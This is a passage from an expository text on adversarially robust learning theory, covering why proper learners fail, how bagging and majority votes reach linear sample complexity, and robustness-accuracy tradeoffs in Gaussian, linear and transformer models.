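A small version of the construction has three inputs, A, B and C, all with the correct label $+1$ and far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains three classifiers, $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$. Each outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one perturbed input, where it wrongly outputs $-1$. That input is near A for $h_A$, near B for $h_B$ and near C for $h_C$. The VC dimension is 1, because labeling two points in every possible way would require a classifier that outputs $-1$ at both, and the class has none.

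Suppose the data consist of two of the three inputs, each with probability one half. If they are A and B, then $h_C$ has zero robust error. The learner sees one example, say A, and can rule out $h_A$. It can't tell whether the other input is B or C, so it has to guess between $h_B$ and $h_C$. A wrong guess gives a robust error of 50%, so the average robust error is 25%. All three classifiers have zero standard error whichever two inputs are used.

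The general construction has $3m$ inputs. Each classifier is vulnerable near $m$ of them, and the data cover only $2m$, so a learner with $m$ examples has seen at most half of those. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any proper learner there is such a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine these families for every $m$ into one class, which still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is therefore a distribution on which the learner fails in this way, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

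### How a vote repairs the failure

In the three-input example, the majority vote of $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ predicts $+1$ everywhere. Its robust error is zero, and the learner needs no data to find it, but the vote is not in the class. The same thing can happen around a single input $x$ if it has three perturbed versions and each of three predictors misclassifies a different one.

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Robust at $x$ |
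|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | wrong | right | right | no |
| Predictor 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| Predictor 3 | right | right | wrong | no |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | yes |

An adversary facing any one predictor can look for a perturbation that fools it. To defeat the vote of the three predictors, the adversary needs a single perturbation that fools at least two of them.

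Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, expresses the difference as a change in the order of two operations. Let $f_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns for a random sample $S$. The average robust error of a single model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1\{f_S(z)\ne y\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The adversary here picks $z$ after seeing the model. As the construction with private mistakes shows, this quantity need not shrink as the sample grows. For a vote, the relevant quantity is

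$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big(f_S(z)\ne y\big)\Big],$$

where the adversary must choose one $z$ to use against the models from all possible samples. If 100 models each err at a different one of 100 perturbations, the first quantity is 100% and the second is 1%. Montasser proves that the second shrinks roughly in proportion to $v/n$ for a sample of $n$ examples, provided some member of the class has zero robust error.

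The proof turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem by fixing, before any sample is drawn, a rule $\phi$ that maps each input $x$ to one of its perturbations. Replacing every input $x$ with $\phi(x)$ does not raise the VC dimension. A robust minimizer that is correct on every perturbation of its training inputs is correct at each $\phi(x)$, so it makes no training errors in the new problem. Standard theory then bounds how often such minimizers err on fresh inputs moved by $\phi$. The bound holds for every rule fixed in advance, including the one that picks the perturbation fooling the largest share of minimizers. It does not cover an attack on one particular trained model, because the rule would then depend on the sample.

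### From an exponential bound to a linear one

Montasser and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, but their bound on the sample size was high. Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the training sample of a fixed size proportional to $v$. It then combines the resulting models into a vote by boosting, a method that adds one model per round and gives more weight to the points that earlier models got wrong. Here the points represent all perturbations of all training inputs. There may be infinitely many perturbations, but they fall into finitely many groups, and each available model gives the same answer throughout a group. Boosting continues until at least 5/9 of the models in the vote are right on every group.

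To show that this vote works on fresh inputs, they reduce it to a small number of models, each trained on few examples. Suppose $k$ of the $m$ training examples are enough to reconstruct the whole vote, and the vote makes no robust errors on the sample. With probability at least $1-\beta$, its robust error is then at most

$$\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\beta)}{m-k}.$$

For $k=100$, $m=10{,}000$ and 99% confidence, this is about 9%. But $k$ can be much larger, because it is of order $v\,v^*$. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs: it is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs at some input. It can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $v=10$, so the 2019 bound can contain a factor of about 20,000 where the standard rate has 10. The learner also makes on the order of $m^v$ calls to RERM, which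 is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and $v=10$.

Other bounds assume a restricted adversary. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour considered perturbation sets with at most $k$ members and obtained a bound for a single RERM model that grows with $v\log k$. A CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ perturbed versions at the usual radius of 8/255, so $\log k$ can reach about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of $\log k$.

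Montasser removed both factors in August 2026 with a much simpler learner, based on bagging. In ordinary bagging, the learner draws many new samples from the training set with replacement, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Montasser's version trains each model by RERM. Each run first picks a number $t$ at random between $n/4$ and $n-1$, then draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ in the training set. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the vote has robust error at most a constant times

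$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\beta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. The dual dimension no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of models in the vote, which is of order $v^*+\ln(1/\beta)$.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026, using ideas that they say emerged from long exchanges with the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Their learner, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by a fair coin toss. Its exact form computes the robust minimizer $h_A$ for each of the $2^m$ subsets $A$ of the $m$ training examples and returns the majority vote of these classifiers.

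The proof is elementary. It starts with $m$ examples on which some member of the class makes no robust errors. For each example $i$, it builds the vote from the other $m-1$ examples and checks whether an adversary can perturb the input of example $i$ so that the vote misclassifies it. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the adversary succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that $q$ is at most $60v$ for any sample size and perturbation set.

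For each failure $i$, we choose one perturbation $z_i$ of $x_i$ at which the vote is wrong. The classifiers from the $2^{m-1}$ subsets that omit example $i$ make up the vote, so at least half of them are wrong at $z_i$. These come from at least $2^{m-2}$ subsets, or a quarter of all $2^m$. The same holds for each of the $q$ failures, so the average subset's classifier errs on at least $q/4$ of the chosen perturbations.

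Some subsets must therefore err often. Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifiers err on at least $q/5$ of the chosen perturbations. None of them errs on more than $q$, and the remaining subsets err on fewer than $q/5$, so

$$\frac q4\le g\,q+(1-g)\frac q5,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g\ge\frac1{16}.$$

At least $2^m/16$ subsets thus make many errors.

The VC dimension now limits how varied these errors can be. Record for each classifier which of the $q$ chosen perturbations it gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma, a classical result, a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most

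$$M=\sum_{j=0}^{\min(v,q)}\binom qj$$

different patterns on $q$ points. For $v=2$ and $q=100$ that is 5,051 patterns out of $2^{100}$. The $2^m/16$ subsets with many errors share at most $M$ patterns, so at least $2^m/(16M)$ of them must have the same one.

That cannot happen too often. If a subset contains example $i$, RERM makes its classifier correct on every perturbation of $x_i$, including $z_i$. A classifier that errs at $z_i$ must therefore come from a subset that omits example $i$. The shared pattern has at least $q/5$ errors, so every subset that produces it omits the same $q/5$ or more examples. At most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do so. Putting the two counts together,

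$$\frac{2^m}{16M}\le2^{m-q/5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad2^{q/5}\le16M .$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$, while $M$ grows only like $q^v$, so $q$ cannot be large. For $v=1$, we have $M=q+1$. The inequality holds at $q=48$, where the left side is $2^{9.6}\approx776$ and the right side is $16\times49=784$, but fails at $q=49$, where the sides are about 891 and 800. So there are at most 48 failures, regardless of the sample size. For general $v$, the same comparison gives $q\le60v$.

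Every example in a random sample is equally likely to have been the one removed, so the vote's expected robust error is at most $60v/m$, or 0.6% when $v=10$ and $m=100{,}000$.

The count does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, but it does require the points $z_i$ to stay the same for all subsets. With a single model, the adversary would choose a perturbation to suit that model, so the points would change from subset to subset and Sauer's lemma would no longer limit the number of patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri also give the argument in terms of information. Each error at $z_i$ reveals that the model was not trained on example $i$, and the errors of models from a class of low VC dimension can reveal only a little of this information.

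The bound so far holds on average over samples. To get a guarantee with high probability, the learner builds one vote from the first $t$ examples for each $t$ between about $m/4$ and $m-1$, then takes the majority of these votes. If the majority fails at some perturbation, at least half of the votes fail there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error. This gives the standard rate for the realizable case, where on the order of $(v+\ln(1/\beta))/\alpha$ examples are enough.

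In the agnostic case, a robust minimizer can err on examples it has trained on, so the counting step no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on retained and omitted examples. They also keep the share of models that answer $+1$ as a score, and use held-out data to choose the cut-off, which need not be one half. If $R^*$ is the best robust error in the class, the resulting classifier satisfies

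$$\mathrm{err}_U(\hat h)\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\ln(1/\beta))}{m}}+\frac{v+\ln(1/\beta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$, for some constant $C$. With $v=10$, $m=10{,}000$ and 99% confidence, the square-root term is 2.1% if $R^*$ is 30% and 0.4% if $R^*$ is 1%, before multiplying by $C$. It follows that on the order of $(v+\ln(1/\beta))/\alpha^2$ examples are enough whatever $R^*$ is, again as in standard learning. Montasser's agnostic bound has an additional factor of $\log^2 n$ under the square root.

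### What the guarantee leaves out

The learner must know the perturbation set and be able to minimize robust errors over all of it. Adversarial training of deep networks only approximates this. A model that is correct on every perturbation PGD found can still be wrong at $z_i$, and the counting proof depends on the model being correct at that point.

The guarantee is also relative to the best robust error in the class, which may be high. In the earlier example with inputs at 0.45 and 0.55, the best robust error is 50%, so a learner with 50% robust error meets the guarantee.

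A stronger adversary can make learning easier by lowering this benchmark. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Standard learning is impossible over an infinite input space because the VC dimension is infinite. But only a constant classifier can be robust, so in the realizable case the learner needs just one example to find the right constant. Conversely, robustness can require a richer class than standard accuracy does. The 2026 theorems compare the two tasks for the same class, so their comparison excludes the additional examples that a larger $v$ would require.

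Some classes allow a proper learner after all. Hanneke and Shaeiri show this for classes with a finite projection number. This is the smallest $k\ge2$ such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of them dissent. For thresholds on a line $k$ is 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is itself a threshold. For intervals $k$ is 3. The sample complexity of the proper learner is of order

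$$\frac{k\,v\log k+\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha}.$$

The class that no proper learner can robustly learn has no finite projection number. Many of its classifiers can vote almost unanimously at every perturbation of the relevant inputs, even though no single classifier in the class matches the majority vote at all of those perturbations.

Robust learning can also require many training runs. Montasser proves that for every $v$ and every sample size there are classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ for which $v^*-1$ calls to RERM are not enough. For any learner limited to that many calls, there is a distribution on which zero robust error is possible but the learner's robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3. The learner therefore needs at least 2,047 calls for $v=10$ and more than two million for $v=20$.

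The case $v=1$, where $v^*=3$, shows why two models can be too few. Montasser's hard class has many classifiers, and at each of the relevant points at most one of them gives a different label from the rest. Suppose RERM returns $f_1$ and $f_2$, neither of which is the perfectly robust classifier. There is one point where the correct label is $+1$ and only $f_1$ differs from the rest, and another where the correct label is $-1$ and only $f_2$ differs.

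| | Correct label $+1$, $f_1$ dissents | Correct label $-1$, $f_2$ dissents |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $f_2$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| A third classifier | $+1$ | $-1$ |

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same answer at the two points, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Montasser arranges the points at random in many separate blocks, most of which do not appear in the training data, so more examples don't help. A third classifier breaks the tie, and the majority is right at both points. For larger $v$, the same argument works against any $v^*-1$ models when they are split into two groups. In standard learning, by contrast, a majority of three models is enough for the optimal rate.

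These are worst cases, and for many natural classes $v^*$ is close to $v$ or polynomial in it. The runs of RERM in either form of bagging are also independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting has to add its models one after another. Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact vote over $2^m$ subsets is infeasible for any sizable sample, but a random selection of subsets can replace it. With that change, their version needs on the order of $v^*+\ln(m/\beta)$ models for each of about $3m/4$ starting portions of the data, so Montasser's takes less computation.

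### Why the Gaussian lower bound still holds

Let $n(D)$ and $n_U(D)$ be the numbers of examples needed for standard and robust learning on a distribution $D$. By the 2026 theorems, the largest values of $n(D)$ and $n_U(D)$ over all distributions agree up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues instead compared $n(D)$ with $n_U(D)$ on the same Gaussian distribution. The largest values can agree even if robust learning needs far more examples than standard learning on many individual distributions.

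Linear classifiers show this most clearly, because the number of examples they need in the worst case is the same with or without an attack. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labeled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. If this dimension is finite, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) learns the class robustly from a number of examples roughly proportional to it. They found that for linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions and any $\ell_p$ ball with $p\ge1$, the adversarial VC dimension is $d+1$, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. For other classes and adversaries, it can be much larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

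A short calculation shows why it cannot exceed $d+1$. A classifier that answers with the sign of $w\cdot x-b$ is robustly correct on $(x_i,y_i)$ when its margin $g_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i-b)$ exceeds some $t\ge0$, which is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. For any $d+2$ labeled examples, there are numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=0,$$

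because these are only $d+1$ linear equations in $d+2$ unknowns. Let $\mu_i=\lambda_iy_i$. Then $\sum_i\mu_ig_i=0$ for every choice of $w$ and $b$. By changing all the signs if necessary, we can also make $\sum_i\mu_i\ge0$. Now suppose that some classifier is robustly correct exactly on the examples with $\mu_i>0$. It has $g_i>t$ on those and $g_i\le t$ on the rest, so

$$\sum_i\mu_ig_i>t\sum_i\mu_i\ge0,$$

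which contradicts the sum being zero. No classifier in the class produces this pattern. The adversary affects only the value of $t$, and the argument works for every $t\ge0$, including the standard case $t=0$.

In the worst case, linear classifiers need on the order of $d$ examples to reach a fixed accuracy, with or without an adversary. Standard learning needs fewer examples on an easy distribution, but an adversary can cancel some or all of that reduction. The following table gives orders of magnitude for $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the target error.

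| Distribution | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest one | $d$ = 10,000 | $d$ = 10,000 |
| Two Gaussian clouds | 1 | $\sqrt d$ = 100 |
| Separated classes, no robust margin left over | constant | $d$ = 10,000 |
| Separated classes, $R/\gamma_r=10$ | at most 100 | at most 100 |

With two Gaussian clouds, robust accuracy requires more examples than standard accuracy but far fewer than the worst case. In the earlier million-dimensional problem, 25 examples were enough for robust accuracy, while a guarantee for every distribution would need about a million. A vote cannot remove the need for extra examples to achieve robustness, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every classifier a learner might return.

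When the classes are separated but there is no spare robust margin, the adversary cancels the whole reduction in the data needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Cullina and colleagues' result could not have shown this, because a VC lower bound guarantees only that some hard distribution exists, and that distribution may be just as hard for standard learning. The distributions that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use are hard for robust learning but easy for standard learning.

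### Which comparison applies in practice

Someone who trains a model faces one distribution, and it is rarely the hardest. Suppose a class has VC dimension one million and the training set has 50,000 images. The leading term of the worst-case bound is then $v/m=20$, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Yet large networks trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images classify new images well, so these images must be far easier for them than the worst case. For such a model, the useful comparison is between standard and robust learning on the same data. The Gaussian theorem shows that a gap between the two is possible, and Schmidt and colleagues used learning curves to measure one for particular training methods.

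The worst-case comparison is more useful when data are plentiful relative to the complexity of the class. For a linear classifier on 50 measurements and 100,000 examples, $v/m$ is about 0.05%. In the realizable case, even with a constant of 20, an adversary could raise the robust error only about 1 percentage point above the best in the class. More data would then reduce the error only slightly, and any large robust error must come from the choice of class, the perturbation set or an imperfect search for attacks.

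The 2026 results also imply that a large robust generalization gap does not by itself prove that the sample is too small, because a single robust minimizer can fail on new inputs even when the sample contains enough information for a vote to succeed. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would generalize better or reduce robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. Each additional network would require another full run of adversarial training.

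## The view that robustness and accuracy conflict in the data itself

The difficulties described so far come from learning a robust classifier from a limited sample. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. On some distributions, an adversary can reverse the features that make a classifier accurate on ordinary inputs, so every classifier has to give up some standard accuracy or some robust accuracy. They proved this for one simple distribution, and later papers calculated the exact tradeoff for others.

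### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Let $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.03$ and $p=0.95$.

Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

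Now suppose an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.06$. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

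| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best possible on ordinary inputs, using all features | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No classifier has robust accuracy above 95%. An adversary can give the weak features mean zero in both classes by shifting them by only 0.03. They then carry no information, so the classifier can use only $x_1$.

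### The theorem and its proof

Tsipras and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 97% standard accuracy has at most 57%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

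The proof compares an attacked example of one class with an ordinary example of the other. Suppose the adversary subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature and leaves $x_1$ alone. The weak features of an attacked positive example then have mean $-\eta$, the same as in an ordinary negative example. The two differ only in $x_1$, which is $+1$ with probability $p$ in the attacked positive example and $1-p$ in the ordinary negative one. Any input is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times as likely among attacked positive examples as among ordinary negative ones.

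This ratio limits how well a classifier $h$ can do on attacked positives:

$$\Pr\big(h=+1\mid\text{attacked positive}\big)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\Pr\big(h=+1\mid\text{ordinary negative}\big).$$

The left side is the accuracy of $h$ on attacked positive examples, and the probability on the right is its standard error on negative ones. The same inequality holds with the classes exchanged. Averaging the two inequalities shows that the robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error, and the standard error is at most $\delta$.

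The proof applies even to a classifier whose designer knows the distribution exactly, so unlimited data does not remove the conflict. It makes a learner trained only for standard accuracy less robust, because it leads to the classifier in the middle row of the table. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, more data is enough to achieve robustness.

As in the Gaussian lower bound, the same shift works against every model that relies on the weak features, including models trained on separate samples. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may be one reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

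The conflict depends on $p$ being less than 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, one classifier would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The model therefore resembles a real task only if robust features alone don't determine the label. People seem to recognize photographs accurately without being fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that robust features do determine the label for images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features and would lose accuracy when training prevents them from using those features.

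### How adversarial training drops the weak features

In the robust margin derived earlier for a linear classifier, a weight $w_i>0$ on a weak feature adds $\eta w_i$ to the average margin, and the adversary subtracts $\varepsilon w_i$. With $\eta=0.03$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$, each unit of weight lowers the average attacked margin by 0.03. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalizes small margins, gives the weak features zero weight if it minimizes the adversarial loss. Its standard and robust accuracy are then both $p$. If $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt d$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, a support vector machine that minimizes the ordinary loss has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

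They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then tried ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added less correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

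Deep networks also lose standard accuracy under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy grew with the perturbation radius, which was the same in training and testing.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
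| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Using unaltered images for half of each training batch recovered some of the lost standard accuracy but reduced robustness. At a radius of 8/255, standard accuracy rose to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. On MNIST, the loss in standard accuracy was smaller. The ordinary network had 99.3% standard accuracy, while networks trained at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 had 99.4% and 97.4%, respectively.

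### Why the effect reverses between small and large samples

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can also improve standard accuracy when there are few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. As they trained on larger subsets of the data, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse on ordinary inputs than networks with standard training. They argue that the perturbed examples act as extra training data, from which the network learns to ignore changes that should not matter. This helps when there are too few examples to learn a good standard classifier, but with more examples, the loss of useful fragile features outweighs the benefit.

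Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the same reversal mathematically. Their model predicts a number $y=x\cdot\theta_0+\text{noise}$ from normally distributed features, and the adversary may move $x$ by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon$. For a coefficient vector $\theta$, the worst squared error is

$$\big(|y-x\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 .$$

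Adversarial training therefore tends to produce shorter coefficient vectors. When there are fewer examples than features, training with a moderate $\varepsilon$ lowers the expected squared error on ordinary inputs, because shrinking the coefficients makes the model less sensitive to noise in the sample. When there are ten examples per feature, the error barely changes while $\varepsilon$ is small, then rises quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows.

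With unlimited data, the best compromises between standard error and error under attack are all scaled-down copies of the true coefficients $\theta_0$. Suppose $\theta_0$ has length equal to the standard deviation of the noise, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. In units of the noise variance, the true coefficients have a standard error of 1 and an error under attack of 2.05. Multiplying them by about 0.52 minimizes the error under attack at 1.76 but raises the standard error to 1.23. As long as the labels contain noise, the two errors conflict for every $\varepsilon$ above zero.

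### Standard error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the tradeoff into a training method. They start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify that input correctly but give a different answer somewhere in the perturbation set. They call the probability of the second case the boundary error, because the input then lies within reach of the classifier's decision boundary. So

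$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates on successive intervals of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has zero standard error, but an adversary can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ has a standard error of 50% and no boundary error, and its robust error is the lowest possible. The example depends on the classes touching, so it does not describe photographs if they are r-separated, meaning that any two from different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, with $r$ at least as large as the adversary's radius.

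Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace each count with a smoother loss. Let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the predicted label. Their objective for two classes is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{x'\in U(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

One choice for $\phi$ is the hinge loss, $\phi(a)=\max(1-a,0)$, which is at least 1 whenever $a\le0$. The first term is then at least 1 on every misclassified input. If an input is correctly classified but a perturbation changes the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs for some $x'$, so the second term is at least 1. The sum is therefore at least the robust error. Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper bound and show that it is almost exact for some distributions.

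The method is called TRADES. For more than two classes, the second term measures how much the network's output differs between $x$ and $x'$, and $1/\lambda$ becomes a weight on that term. The correct label appears only in the first term. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues instead compares the output on $x'$ with the correct label, and offers no separate control over the two kinds of error.

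On CIFAR-10, changing the weight lowers one error and raises the other. The figures below are for a medium-sized network, a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step attack.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight increases, each point of reduction in robust error adds more standard error. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cuts robust error by 18 points and adds 4 points of standard error. Raising it from 1 to 5 cuts robust error by only 6 more points and adds another 5 points of standard error. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

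A sweep like this measures what one training method can achieve, which may be less than the data allow. With a larger network, TRADES at weight 1 had 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture had 87.3% and 47.0% under the same type of attack. TRADES was better on both measures, so at least part of the earlier loss came from the method. At weight 6, TRADES had 84.9% standard and 56.6% robust accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network of that size had 95.3% standard accuracy.

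### An exact curve for two Gaussian clouds

For some distributions, the limit for all classifiers can be calculated. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) does this for two classes drawn from spherical Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The positive class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, which need not be half, and the adversary can move an input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$.

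They first show that linear classifiers are enough. Any classifier has a region where it wrongly answers $-1$ on positive inputs, and an attack enlarges this region by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged. Replacing the error regions of both classes with half-spaces of the same probability, perpendicular to $\mu$, therefore never increases the robust error. The two half-spaces might overlap but leave no gap, and shrinking them until they meet at a single boundary cannot increase the errors. So a neural network of any size does no better than a linear classifier that compares the input's position along $\mu$ with a threshold $c$.

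Writing $m=\|\mu\|_2$, the robust error at threshold $c$ is

$$\pi\,\Phi(c-m+\varepsilon)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi(-c-m+\varepsilon),$$

and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the standard error. The threshold that minimizes the robust error is

$$c^*=\frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2(m-\varepsilon)} .$$

Dobriban and colleagues plot the case $m=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The best threshold is 0.69 for the standard error and 1.39 for the robust error. For any threshold between these two, no other classifier lowers one error without raising the other.

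| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

The first 0.6-point increase in standard error lowers robust error by 1.7 points, but the next 1.9-point increase lowers it by only another 0.6. On unaltered inputs, moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 reduces accuracy on the rare positive class from 62% to 35%, while accuracy on the common class rises from 95% to 99%.

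The tradeoff vanishes when the two classes are equally common. The logarithm is then zero, so both thresholds are zero and the best standard classifier is also the most robust one. The attack brings the clouds closer together but leaves their midpoint where it was. When one class is more common, the best threshold favours that class more strongly as the clouds get closer.

Adding a third class can bring the conflict back. Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes whose data form clouds in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The best standard classifier assigns an interval to the middle class. A classifier that never predicts the middle class can be more robust because it has only one boundary for the adversary to exploit instead of two.

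### Linear transformers with unlimited data

Equal class sizes do not remove the conflict if the noise is larger in some directions than in others. A theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) covers this case for transformers with linear attention, a simplified version of the neural networks behind current language models. The model receives labeled examples of a new task, followed by a query to classify, and must learn the task from the examples alone, without changing its parameters. Each task uses the same two equally common Gaussian clouds, randomly rotated, and the adversary may alter only the query.

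Kumano proves that adversarial training brings such a model to the lowest possible robust error as the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task both grow. But even in this limit, its standard error stays above the lowest possible by a fixed amount if the adversary has any power ($\varepsilon>0$) and the signal spans directions with at least two different noise levels. This gap disappears if all directions that carry signal have the same noise level. The theorem requires at least as many layers as there are distinct noise levels among these directions, an adversary too weak to cancel the whole difference between the class means, and a smooth, decreasing, convex loss such as the logistic loss.

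The loss of accuracy comes from a difference between two linear classifiers. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the positive class before the rotation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the noise. The best weights for standard accuracy are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which divide each direction's signal by its variance. The best weights for robust accuracy are

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the adversary's radius. Adding the same $\tau$ to every variance changes the relative weights unless the variances are equal.

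For example, take two features with means 3 and 1 and variances 4 and 0.25. The standard weights are $3/4=0.75$ and $1/0.25=4$, so the classifier relies mainly on the second feature. An adversary with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 could cancel that feature's signal. For this radius, $\tau$ is 1 and the robust weights are $3/5=0.6$ and $1/1.25=0.8$.

| | Standard weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
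| Standard error | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Robust error | 19.2% | 10.3% |

The adversarially trained transformer learns the robust weights for each new task, so its standard error is 2.0% no matter how much data it is given. Kumano also proves that, under the same conditions, ordinary training leaves the robust error above its minimum even with unlimited data.

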